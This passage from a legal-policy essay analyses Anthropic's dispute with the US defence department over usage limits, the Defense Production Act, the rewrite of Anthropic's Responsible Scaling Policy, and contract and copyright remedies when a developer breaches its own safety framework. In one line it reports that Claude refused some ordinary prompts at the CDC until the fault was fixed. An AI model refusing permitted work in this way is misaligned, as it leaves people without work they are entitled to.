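The decision may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A think tank allied with Trump opposed the request, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's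 Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A dispute without a breach

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department complained about the two limits, Anthropic's public statements, its supposed demand for a role in operations, and an executive's question about one use of Claude. Government lawyers also cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. None of these complaints concerned a breach of Anthropic's safety framework, and published accounts of the D.C. Circuit's decision do not mention one either.

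The government had some material for an argument about broken commitments, though the department's position did not need one. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause dangerous development on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei. This was an amendment rather than a breach, but a hostile lawyer could still have asked why a company that had just loosened its own rules was so strict about the military's.

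Neither ruling lets the department use Claude outside its terms. Lin left it free to stop buying from Anthropic and choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit let it remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using Anthropic's products in department work. If the government had won both cases, it would have been rid of Claude without gaining a right to use it for mass surveillance. Likewise, neither ruling supports Agency B if it wants to keep its copy and start tracking people.

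### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have had the opposite effect from a designation. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. In March 2020, Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators.

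A supply chain designation excludes a supplier, while an order under the Act would have kept Anthropic as a supplier and, if Hegseth was right about the Act, removed Anthropic's limits. Lin thought the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

The government never issued the order, so no court has decided whether the Act could be used in this way. Making Anthropic serve the military first would clearly be easier than making it do so on different terms. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government might answer that the rule is meant for matters such as price and delivery, or that a policy written specially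 for the department is not "regularly established".

An order to retrain Claude without its refusals would be even harder to defend. The regulations also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude without refusals might count as a different product. Courts have stopped presidents who went further than Congress allowed, even in wartime. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running through a threatened strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority.

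If such an order were lawful, the department could keep the model without the limits, which neither ruling allows. But this permission would come from a statute, so it would not depend on the developer's conduct, and customers like Firm A could not rely on it. Agency B could not rely on the Act just because it is a public body, since someone with power under the Act would first have to issue an order.

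### How the type of contract affects the limits

Whether a usage limit binds a US agency depends a great deal on how the agency got the software.

If an agency bought a commercial product, the limits usually apply. Federal purchasing rules have long required agencies to accept the licence a seller normally offers the public, as long as it is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. Some standard terms fail that test, such as a promise to cover a supplier's legal costs without limit, which an agency generally can't make because it can't commit money that Congress has not approved. A promise not to track people doesn't have this problem because it doesn't commit any money.

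A supplier has much less room to set limits on software if the government paid for all its development. Defence purchasing rules normally give the government "unlimited rights" in such software, including the right to use it for any purpose. Claude does not qualify, because Anthropic developed it as a commercial product. A tool that a contractor builds on top of Claude with public money might qualify, but the government's rights in the tool would not automatically extend to Claude itself.

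The department can also use an *other transaction agreement*, a contract exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. The parties negotiate nearly all of its terms, so a usage limit binds the department if they wrote it into the agreement. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an other transaction agreement.

When an agency reaches a model through another company, it may never have agreed to the developer's limits. The department mostly used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies accepted Anthropic's usage policy. Whether the policy bound the department directly would depend on whether the companies had put it into their own contracts with the department. If they had not, Anthropic's contract claim would be mainly against the companies.

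Even a binding limit gives the developer less control over a federal agency than over Firm A. If the government breaks a contract or infringes a copyright, a supplier can claim damages but can rarely get a court order to make it stop. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has also long used a clause that prevents suppliers of commercial software from suspending the government's access during a dispute over an alleged breach. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the power to suspend access with their ordinary customers.

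An any-lawful-use clause avoids most of these complications by removing the developer's limits in advance. The protection left for other people then depends on the law, some of which the customer may have written. US policy on autonomous weapons, for example, comes largely from a department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The secretary can change the directive without asking Congress or any supplier. The uses that a developer permits by agreeing to "any lawful use" may therefore change after it has agreed.

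A developer's breach could not release an agency with such a clause from usage limits, because the agency would have none. The agency might still want its money back after a serious breach.

### Leaving the rules to legislatures

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier also wants legislatures to settle such questions. Like Hegseth, they appeal to democracy, but they want elected lawmakers to decide what should be illegal, while Hegseth wanted the executive to be free to do anything that was not illegal.

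The difference matters most when the law is out of date. US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The practice affected relatively few people when an analyst had to study the data by hand. An AI model could combine such records for millions of people in an afternoon without a vote in Congress, so it is a stretch to call the result "the decision of the elected government".

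A statute would also work better than a supplier's terms, because Anthropic's limits apply only to Anthropic's models. Within hours of the Pentagon saying it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Amodei dismissed the protections in that deal as "safety theater", but he had no say in them. A legal ban on mass surveillance would apply whichever model the Pentagon used, even if the developer that had argued for the ban broke its own safety framework.

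The proposal's obvious weakness is that legislatures are slow and may never act. Until they do, a developer's limit may be the only specific protection people have. That is a good reason for a developer to ask for limits and for a public body to agree to them, but it doesn't give the developer a right to impose them on a body that refuses.

Agency B agreed to the developer's terms. If a statute required or prohibited the tracking, B would have to follow it regardless of its contract. The case is harder when the law is silent and only B's promise prevents the tracking. B's officials made that promise using their public authority to sign contracts. Someone who believes that government should decide how it uses AI has to explain why the officials' decision to make that promise doesn't count.

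## Cases in which the contractual and legitimacy accounts disagree

If Agency B's promise counts, B is in much the same position as Firm A, because both agreed to the developer's limits and want to know whether the developer's conduct can free them. The contractual account (a serious breach of contract releases the customer) and the legitimacy account (a developer that breaks its own rules loses its right to set rules for others) rest on different ideas of why anyone had to follow the limits.

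| | Contractual account | Legitimacy account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer's claim comes from | The customer's agreement | The developer's knowledge of the risks and its record of following safety rules itself |
| Who can invoke its loss | Normally only the customer that signed | Anyone whom the developer asks to defer to it, including the public |
| What triggers the loss | A serious failure to do something the contract requires | Conduct that gives people good reason to distrust the developer, whether or not it broke a promise |
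| Whether the loss comes in degrees | Mostly not; the customer may end the contract or it may not, though damages vary | Yes |
| How the developer can restore it | By correcting the breach in time; the customer can also choose to continue | By admitting the fault, repairing it and behaving well for a while |
| What follows from the loss | The customer may stop performing and leave, and gives up the licence | People may stop taking the developer's word, but keep any other reasons they have to follow its limits |

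On the legitimacy account, a developer can lose authority through conduct that broke no contract, and anyone who hears of that conduct may act on it. But the loss of authority does not cancel what deployers owe the developer under contract, just as a company with a terrible credit rating can still collect its customers' debts.

### A serious breach of a framework outside the contract

In Firm A's case, the developer released a model without the cyber safeguard its framework required, and A's contract doesn't mention the framework.

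On the contractual account, A is not released, because the developer broke no promise to A. Anthropic's early documents fit this view of what a framework is for. In the first edition of its policy, Anthropic wrote that its commitments "do not alter current uses of Claude", and in announcing the policy it compared it to the testing carmakers do before a car goes on sale.

On the legitimacy account, the developer's breach allows Firm A to stop relying on the developer's assurances, for example that the model is ready for a new clinical use. Firm A still can't drop its clinicians, because it promised to use them and the patients need them. Similarly, a driver who has agreed not to race a leased car may learn that the maker skipped one of its own crash tests. She then has good reason to doubt the maker's assurance that the brakes are fine, and she may want a different car, but racing the car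 is still a bad idea.

The accounts disagree about whether the breach changes anything between the developer and A, but they agree on what A most wanted to know. They differ more over the strangers whom the safeguard should have protected. The strangers signed nothing, so on the contractual account they have no contract to end, but on the legitimacy account they have as much right as anyone to stop treating the developer as an authority on safety.

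### A minor breach of a framework inside the contract

Suppose A had negotiated a clause requiring the developer to follow its framework, and the developer finished a round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did. On the contractual account, the developer has wronged A, and A can claim damages, although it would struggle to show any loss. On the legitimacy account, the delay hardly matters. A is not released on either account, because the delay is far too small to be a material breach.

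The wording of the clause could change this. If A owed its monthly fee only when the developer finished its tests on time, A would owe nothing for a month in which the tests were late, and it could keep the money without thinking any less of the developer.

The review in which Anthropic reported the late tests contains a harder example. The policy called for tests that left a safety margin against a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, because its techniques could not confidently predict it. It relied instead on observation and rough estimates, and judged the risk minimal.

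If a developer had promised this margin to a customer, "we don't know how to measure it" would probably not excuse the failure, because people who promise difficult things in contracts usually take on the risk of failing. On the legitimacy account, the promise itself is more worrying than the failure to keep it. A developer that asks for deference because it understands the risks should know which measurements it can make. Still, a developer that finds such a mistake, publishes it and corrects the policy gives people some reason to trust it, though doing so would count for very little in a claim for damages.

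### A serious breach that the developer discloses and repairs

Suppose the framework is again part of A's contract, and the contract gives the developer 30 days to correct a breach. The developer releases the model without the safeguard, and A gives notice the same day. The developer admits the breach publicly on day 5 and adds the safeguard on day 20. On the contractual account, A must stay in the contract but can claim for any loss before the safeguard was added. On the legitimacy account, the developer has lost some authority and regained part of it, because its admission and repair suggest that it can still correct itself.

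The two accounts disagree if the facts change slightly. Suppose the developer adds the safeguard on day 20 but never tells the public that it was missing. A still can't end the contract, but the developer will lose far more trust if outsiders discover the breach later than if it had admitted it. Or suppose the developer admits everything at once but needs 45 days to build the safeguard. A may then end the contract, even though the developer has responded to its mistake about as well as anyone could ask.

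Under its current approach, Anthropic could fix a breach without disclosing it. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic commits to investigating staff reports of noncompliance and to notifying its board promptly if it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, but it says only that it "may" tell the public. It also plans to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. Unless a customer's contract requires Anthropic to report breaches, the customer might not learn of one in time to give notice.

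### An amendment before any breach

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best real example of a developer weakening a commitment before acting against it.

In the first edition of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety procedures fell behind its models, and added that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. As late as May 2025, it described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

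The promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces through the editions. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second edition on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

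In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with three narrower ones:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will match their protections, and delay if it has to.
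- If one rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

It also committed to publishing a report every three to six months on its models' risks and why it thinks the benefits justify them. According to GovAI, the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had become dangerous. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial did not settle how much they would help someone make a weapon. Governments had been slow to act. The company also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, since RAND, a US research organisation, considered the highest level of security against state hackers "currently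 not possible". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a less familiar reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher danger lines, so the company was under enormous pressure to find that no model had. He does not think the company actually made unreasonable judgements. This is a good argument against promises that are very costly to keep once triggered, but it is awkward for a company that asks others to trust its assessments, because commercial pressure on those assessments existed before the pause promise and will continue without it.

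Critics objected mainly to how Anthropic and its staff had described the old promise. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed some of this but conceded that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they now look, which he said "merits criticism". Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

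Customers may have formed the same impression. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the old promise as a big part of the company's pitch to businesses and consumers. This is the episode's closest parallel to Firm A, although a customer would still have to prove that the promise had influenced them.

Defenders reply that an open change is better than a silent breach. GovAI described three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have put it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer the third option. Even thezvi thinks breaking the commitments officially showed more integrity than breaking them quietly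 later.

This reply is convincing about how Anthropic should have withdrawn the promise, but it doesn't help people who had already acted on it. Thomas said that staff were discussing something like the new policy as early as January 2025, so for about a year outsiders relied on a promise that some people inside the company hoped to replace. That was not necessarily dishonest, since thezvi confirmed that the board had approved the changes only "very recently". But someone choosing an employer partly because of the pause commitment would surely have wanted to know that staff were discussing replacing it.

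On the contractual account, none of this affects an ordinary customer, because Anthropic had not promised its customers to pause, and changing a policy does not violate it. If a customer's contract had the May 2025 edition attached, Anthropic's promise to that customer would remain in force after the rewrite, and Anthropic would breach that promise if it later went ahead without the old safeguards. If the contract instead required Anthropic to follow its policy "as updated from time to time", any weakening of the policy would also weaken the customer's protection.

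On the legitimacy account, the rewrite doesn't change Anthropic's knowledge of the risks, but it weakens the company's claim to follow demanding rules itself, because it removed the rule that could have required the greatest sacrifice. The loss of legitimacy seems fairly small, since Anthropic explained the change, kept its existing protections and made the change before reaching the levels at which the old rule would have been hardest to follow. The loss would have been much larger if Anthropic had deleted the rule the night before a release that the rule prohibited.

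In *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, called voluntary commitments "worthless". It complained that Anthropic had kept its two limits on the military but dropped the promise that might have slowed the race to build dangerous systems. Despite having almost no faith in Anthropic's promises, PauseAI gave the company credit for keeping the two limits and did not conclude that the Pentagon could ignore its terms.

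The amendment case separates the two accounts more sharply than the other three because it involves no breach. When a developer breaks a promise, both sides are assessing the same event, and they mostly argue about who may complain and how much it matters. After an amendment, a contract lawyer usually has nothing to assess, while someone concerned with legitimacy has almost as much to assess as after a breach, including the developer's reasons, how much warning it gave and who had relied on the old wording. Contract lawyers would also treat a rule deleted a year in advance much like one deleted the night before, unless the contract required notice or the developer had acted in bad faith.

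### Whether a power to amend weakens the promise

Anthropic's defenders point out that the company could always revise its policy. If so, the policy may not have been much of a commitment.

Contract lawyers call a promise *illusory* if the person making it remains free to do whatever they like, as in "I'll sell you my car if I feel like it." But a promise that one side may change later is not always illusory. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that if their jobs disappeared it would find them other management posts, unless a change materially affected its business plans. It ended the policy in 1992, and some former managers sued. In *Asmus v Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for the company. It held that an employer could end an open-ended policy of this kind after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits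 that employees had already earned. It also held that the promise was not illusory, because the company had to keep it while the policy was in force.

Under this reasoning, a customer whose contract includes a safety framework could hold the developer to the current wording but could not insist that it never change. The customer's best argument might be that changes require reasonable notice. Anthropic undertakes to publish a new version of its policy "prior to or on its effective date", which allows it to give no advance notice, and version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. An arbitrator might well think that a customer who had bargained for the old version deserved more notice.

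On the legitimacy account, the effect depends on how open the developer was about its power to amend. If it says from the start that it may amend its commitment, people will rely on the commitment less and have less to complain about when it does. They will also have less reason to defer to the developer in the meantime. A developer can't fairly claim the trust that a firm promise earns and then, when the promise becomes burdensome, invoke the clause that lets it amend. Habryka makes more or less this complaint, and it seems right.

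Karnofsky answers that "we can revise anytime" poorly describes what happened. He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. He wants some friction, though less than he met, and he wants people to judge each change on its merits without assuming that a looser commitment is a worse one. Friction inside a company does restrain it, but customers and the public can't see that friction, so they can hardly be expected to give the company much credit for it.

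Deployers and regulators can see how the company uses its power to amend the policy. Anthropic amended it four more times between April and July 2026, and its log shows that not every change weakened it. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, the authority to request outside reviews of its risk reports. A developer that regularly tightens its rules has a better claim to a power to amend them than one that uses it only when a rule is inconvenient.

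### A mixed account

Each account seems partly right. Firm A's promise about clinicians shouldn't depend on A's opinion of the developer, but it would be odd if a deliberate breach made no difference to how much anyone trusted the developer afterwards. One way to keep both points is to have the contract determine what the customer owes and legitimacy affect how much weight people give to the developer's interpretation of the contract.

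Safety policies and usage terms both need interpretation. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Usage terms also contain many words that somebody has to apply to particular facts, such as whether reminding someone to take a tablet is a medical decision. Agency B would face a similar question if it wanted to count the mobile phones passing through a railway station, without identifying their owners, and the developer called this tracking. The developer's breach doesn't alter B's promise not to track people, but B can now reasonably ask for a neutral opinion on what counts as tracking.

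In *Kisor v Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should defer to a government agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely unclear and the reading is reasonable. The reading must also draw on the agency's expertise and reflect its "fair and considered judgment", which rules out a position taken for convenience in a lawsuit. No court owes an AI company this kind of deference, but the conditions are useful for assessing a developer in breach. Such a developer may have kept all its expertise while giving people reason to doubt that its readings of its own terms are fair and considered.

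English courts can review how a company formed an opinion that its contract makes decisive. BP's contract with Renford Braganza, an engineer on one of its tankers, denied his family a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, he had caused his own death. He disappeared from the ship in 2009, and BP concluded that he had killed himself. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for his widow because the company had not reached its opinion properly. A developer that suspends a customer on suspicion of a violation, as Anthropic's terms allow, might face similar scrutiny under English law. Evidence that the developer had recently ignored its own rules wouldn't decide the case, but a judge might look harder at how the developer reached its view.

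The public can also change how it reads a developer's commitments. After the rewrite, thezvi proposed that when Anthropic's policy says the company is "committed" to something, people should read this as "intending" to do it. Thomas preferred "committed to under this policy". In a separate exchange, Thomas said he thinks the company does follow its published policies and that people should criticise it loudly if it doesn't. Both could be right, since a company can follow every policy while it is in force and still give people reason not to rely on the same commitments appearing in the next one.

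The mixed account does not make the customer's reading more reliable. B wants to count phones, so it has an interest in a narrow definition of tracking and should ask someone with no stake in the answer.

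## What a released deployer may do with the system

If a developer's breach releases a deployer from their contract, the deployer may stop using the system, but it can't keep using it and ignore the contract's restrictions, because the same contract gave it the right to use the system. Similarly, someone who rents a holiday cottage and finds the boiler broken may be able to go home and get her money back, but she can't stay without paying and ignore the ban on smoking.

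A licence to use an AI model also usually ends with the contract that granted it. To use the model without limits, a released deployer would need permission from another source, or a model that nobody owns. Firm A has neither, but Agency B might be able to argue that nobody owns its copy.

### The choice after a licensor's breach

The clearest recent statement of the American rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019). In 2012 Tempnology, which made Coolcore exercise clothing, gave Mission a licence to use the Coolcore trademarks until July 2016. Tempnology filed for bankruptcy in September 2015 and "rejected" the agreement, which bankruptcy law treats as a breach. It then claimed that Mission had lost the right to use the trademarks. The court disagreed, because a breach does not undo a licence that the licensor has already granted.

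Justice Elena Kagan compared Mission to a law firm that leases a photocopier from a dealer who has promised to service it every month. If the dealer stops coming, according to Arnold & Porter (2019), the firm can keep the copier, go on paying and sue for the loss caused by the missed services, or it can stop paying, return the copier and sue for damages. The choice belongs to the firm, and the dealer can't, in Kagan's words quoted by Reorg, "get back the copier just by refusing to show up for a service appointment".

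In Kagan's example, the firm can keep the copier only if it keeps paying for it. Under a similar rule in the bankruptcy statute, licensees of patents and some other intellectual property may carry on as long as they make the payments in the contract. According to National Law Review, the decision leaves both sides' obligations under the licence in place. Westlaw's *Rejection equals breach, not termination* (2019) quotes Kagan as writing that the licensee can continue to do "whatever the license authorizes". If a licence authorises medical use only with a clinician, that limit still applies after the developer's breach.

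Mission was not trying to escape any limit on use, so the court did not rule on one. But Kagan's reasoning should apply outside bankruptcy, because she took it from ordinary contract law. SCOTUSblog explains that she gave "breach" the same meaning in the bankruptcy statute as it has everywhere else.

The rule does prevent a developer that regrets selling a long contract cheaply from cancelling it by breaking its own promises. This protection is worth more to B than to A because B's copy of the model is on B's own computers, just as the photocopier was in the law firm's office. A's model is on the developer's servers, so the developer can still cut A off.

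### Firm A's last four months

Firm A paid $1.2 million for twelve months, or $100,000 a month. If it decides to leave after eight months, $400,000 of that payment is unused. The table applies if A has proved a breach serious enough to end the contract and no clause makes the fee non-refundable.

| What A does | Claim for unused months | Clinician rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stops using the model at once | $400,000 | No new recommendations to review |
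| Uses it for two more months while moving its clinics, then stops | $200,000 | Applies for two months |
| Uses it for all four months | None, though A can claim any loss from the missing safeguard | Applies for four months |

A can't both use the model for four months and recover the $400,000, and it can't drop the clinicians in any of the three cases.

A probably wants to move the clinics gradually. To do so without seeming to continue the contract, it would do best to negotiate a wind-down clause before it signs. Willamette University (2018) describes such a clause in Mission, which kept the agreement's terms in force for a period after either side ended it. A similar clause would let A move its patients in an orderly way, with a clinician still checking each recommendation until the last clinic had moved.

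The price of a replacement also matters. If A finds a similar model for $115,000 a month, it can claim the extra $60,000 over the four months as well as its refund. If the replacement costs only $70,000 a month, the developer may argue that A needs just $280,000 to be as well off as before. A could answer that it wants back the money it paid for service it will never receive. The *Restatement* generally lets the injured party choose to recover that money instead.

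A also shouldn't wait too long. Mission's licence expired during the bankruptcy, and O'Melveny point out that in such a case the licensee can claim only for the licensor's failures while the licence was in force. If A spends its last four months using the model and arguing about whether it may leave, it will have no unused months left to claim for.

### Clauses that outlast the contract

A deployer that leaves the contract is still bound by some of its terms. Commercial contracts usually list the clauses that continue afterwards, such as confidentiality, arbitration and limits on liability. Judges often enforce such clauses even without a list, since a clause about how to settle disputes would be useless if it ended as soon as a dispute arose.

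A serious breach by one party does not necessarily remove the limits on its liability. In *Photo Production v Securicor* (1980), a guard whom Securicor had sent to protect a factory lit a small fire that burned it down, costing the owners about £615,000. The House of Lords still let Securicor rely on a clause limiting its responsibility for its employees' acts, because the two companies had agreed on how to divide such risks. If a deployer had signed terms like Anthropic's, which generally cap liability at twelve months' fees, the cap would probably also apply to a claim that the developer failed to maintain a promised safeguard.

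For a deployer that wants to escape a restriction that outlasts its contract, the best precedent is *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909). A company that put up advertising posters dismissed its manager, Atkinson, without the notice it owed him. The House of Lords held that this breach freed him from his promise not to compete with the company after he left. English judges have since questioned how far the decision goes. But a deployer that had promised not to build a rival model for two years after leaving could argue from Atkinson's case that the developer's serious breach of their contract ended that promise.

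The case would not help A keep the model. Atkinson regained the freedom to earn his living that he'd had before he took the job, but he gained no right to keep the company's property.

Suppose A has stored 3,000 recommendations that no clinician has reviewed, and it sends them to clinics the week after it leaves. It no longer uses the model, but it is doing what the clinician rule was meant to prevent. A developer can cover this case by stating in the contract that the rule applies to every recommendation the model has produced, whenever the customer uses it. Regardless of the contract, a clinic that follows those recommendations unchecked could be negligent.

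### Agency B's working copy

Like the law firm with the photocopier, Agency B can keep its copy of the model and honor its promise not to track people without their consent. If the breach is serious enough, it can instead end the contract and give up the copy.

Giving up software usually means deleting it. The terms of *World of Warcraft*, Blizzard's online game, are typical. Sookman (2010), in *Teachings from the Blizzard WoW Case*, reports that players had to destroy their copies as soon as the agreement ended, though they didn't have to return anything. If B's contract has no such clause, B might argue that it bought a permanent copy and that only the developer's support has ended. Whether that argument succeeds will depend on the contract's wording, and developers normally license copies rather than sell them.

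Public bodies that want wider rights have to bargain for them. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes guidance that the US defence department published in August 2025 on securing the rights to maintain, repair and upgrade its AI systems. The department had learned from experience that it needed such rights. In 2006 congressional auditors found that the Army and Air Force could not maintain some equipment as they wished, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, because they had not obtained rights to the technical data. A supplier's breach may entitle an agency to compensation, but it does not give the agency rights it failed to buy.

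If B keeps its copy anyway and starts tracking people, the developer can sue for breach of contract, but it may not get much money. Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses* explains that contract damages put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. The developer would be hardly any richer if B had kept its promise, so it would do better to ask for an *injunction*, a court order to stop the tracking. Judges usually refuse one where money would be enough, but here it clearly would not be. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English judge stopped the opera singer Johanna Wagner from performing at a rival theatre after she had promised to sing only at Lumley's. B's promise is of the same kind, because B can keep it by not tracking people. If B is a US federal agency, however, the developer can rarely get such an order.

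Copyright offers much stronger remedies. Google lists statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work, the infringer's profits, an injunction, the seizure of copies and legal costs. But breaking a licence term does not always infringe copyright. A licensee that ignores a *condition*, which limits what the licence permits, is copying without permission. If it breaks a *covenant*, which is an ordinary promise, the licensor usually has only a contract claim.

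*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading example of a condition. Robert Jacobsen managed a group of model railway enthusiasts who wrote a program for controlling trains and offered it as a free download. Their licence allowed people to change and distribute the program "provided that" they met certain requirements. Katzer's company allegedly copied some of the files into its own product without the required authors' names, copyright notices and description of changes. A federal appeals court held that these requirements were conditions, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement. It relied on the words "provided that" and on the importance of the requirements to a group that had asked for no money.

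In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court made the test stricter. MDY sold Glider, a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. Blizzard's terms prohibited such programs, and Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright. The court held that a licensee infringes only by exceeding the licence in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, as Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011) explains. Those rights include copying, adapting and distributing the work. Glider did not copy or alter the game, so the ban was only a covenant.

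Blizzard had pointed out that a computer copies a game into its memory every time someone plays. In a passage that Terekhov posted to a mailing list (*MDY v. BLIZZARD*, 2010), the court answered that, if such copying were enough, software companies could turn any conduct they disliked into copyright infringement. Mondaq's *Appeals Court World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe* says that a limit on distributing copies could be a condition of the license, but a ban on harassing other players could not.

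B's promise not to track people looks much more like the ban on harassment, because tracking someone doesn't copy or alter the model, even if B runs the model to do it. Most AI contracts are also drafted in ways that suggest such a promise is a covenant. Google cites one court that found a covenant partly because the agreement let the licensee correct its breach, and another that found one where the term was in a separate section from the licence. Anthropic's terms allow 30 days to correct a breach, and developers usually put their usage policies in separate documents.

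B could still infringe copyright if it has to retrain its copy of the model to make it do the tracking. Retraining alters the model, and the copyright owner has the exclusive right to adapt the work. If the licence permits retraining only for approved purposes, that limit could be a condition of the licence.

B could also infringe by running the model after ending the contract. While the licence lasts, B has permission to run the model, and tracking people only breaks a promise. Once the licence ends, every copy of the model that B's computers make in memory could infringe, even when they are answering taxpayers' letters. B may therefore be in more legal danger as a released customer that keeps its copy than as a customer in breach. The developer could produce the same result by ending B's licence because of the tracking.

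### Whether anyone owns a model's weights

All of this assumes the developer has a copyright in the model. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think it probably does not.

A model's outputs are the easier case. The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author, and it compares a person who types a prompt to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist. If anyone owns a recommendation the model wrote for Firm A, it is more likely to be A than the developer.

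Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of individual numbers. They also argue that weights are functional, because they are the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output. US copyright does not protect procedures or methods of operation. They cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and European law.

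A developer could reply by citing *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The camera made the image, but the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, light and background. A developer makes thousands of choices about data and training, so perhaps it deserves similar credit. But a photographer can see in advance roughly what the picture will look like, whereas no engineer knows what a particular weight will be, or usually what it does. The developer could also point out that software has copyright despite being functional, but that protection covers what a programmer expressed in writing the code.

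No court appears to have decided since then whether a developer owns a copyright in its weights. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule that a work needs a human author, in a case about a picture that Stephen Thaler said his computer had made by itself. The ruling supports Henderson and Lemley's argument, though the judges left open how much a human must contribute when using AI. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Those two cases concerned other people's copyright, and a finding that a model contains a copy of a song gives the songwriter a claim but does little to support the developer's own claim to the weights.

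If Henderson and Lemley are right, B faces much less legal risk in keeping its copy. The developer may own copyright in the software that runs the model, but they think B could usually rewrite that software without much difficulty. Trade secret law is a better option for the developer if it has kept the weights secret, because that law can cover someone who uses a secret beyond what they agreed to. It wouldn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download.

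The developer would still have B's promise, though even this might be open to challenge. Henderson and Lemley report that some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect, because enforcing it would give the owner a right that Congress withheld. They expect courts applying this rule to be less likely to enforce bans on building competing models than limits on harmful use. B's promise is about tracking people rather than copying, so it seems fairly safe. But it binds only B, and would not bind another agency that got the copy from B.

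When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction to enforce its usage terms, even though people were openly using image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without consent. Meta had sent copyright notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread. B might reasonably conclude that nobody will sue it, but that wouldn't make the tracking permissible.

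### The developer's own misconduct as a defence

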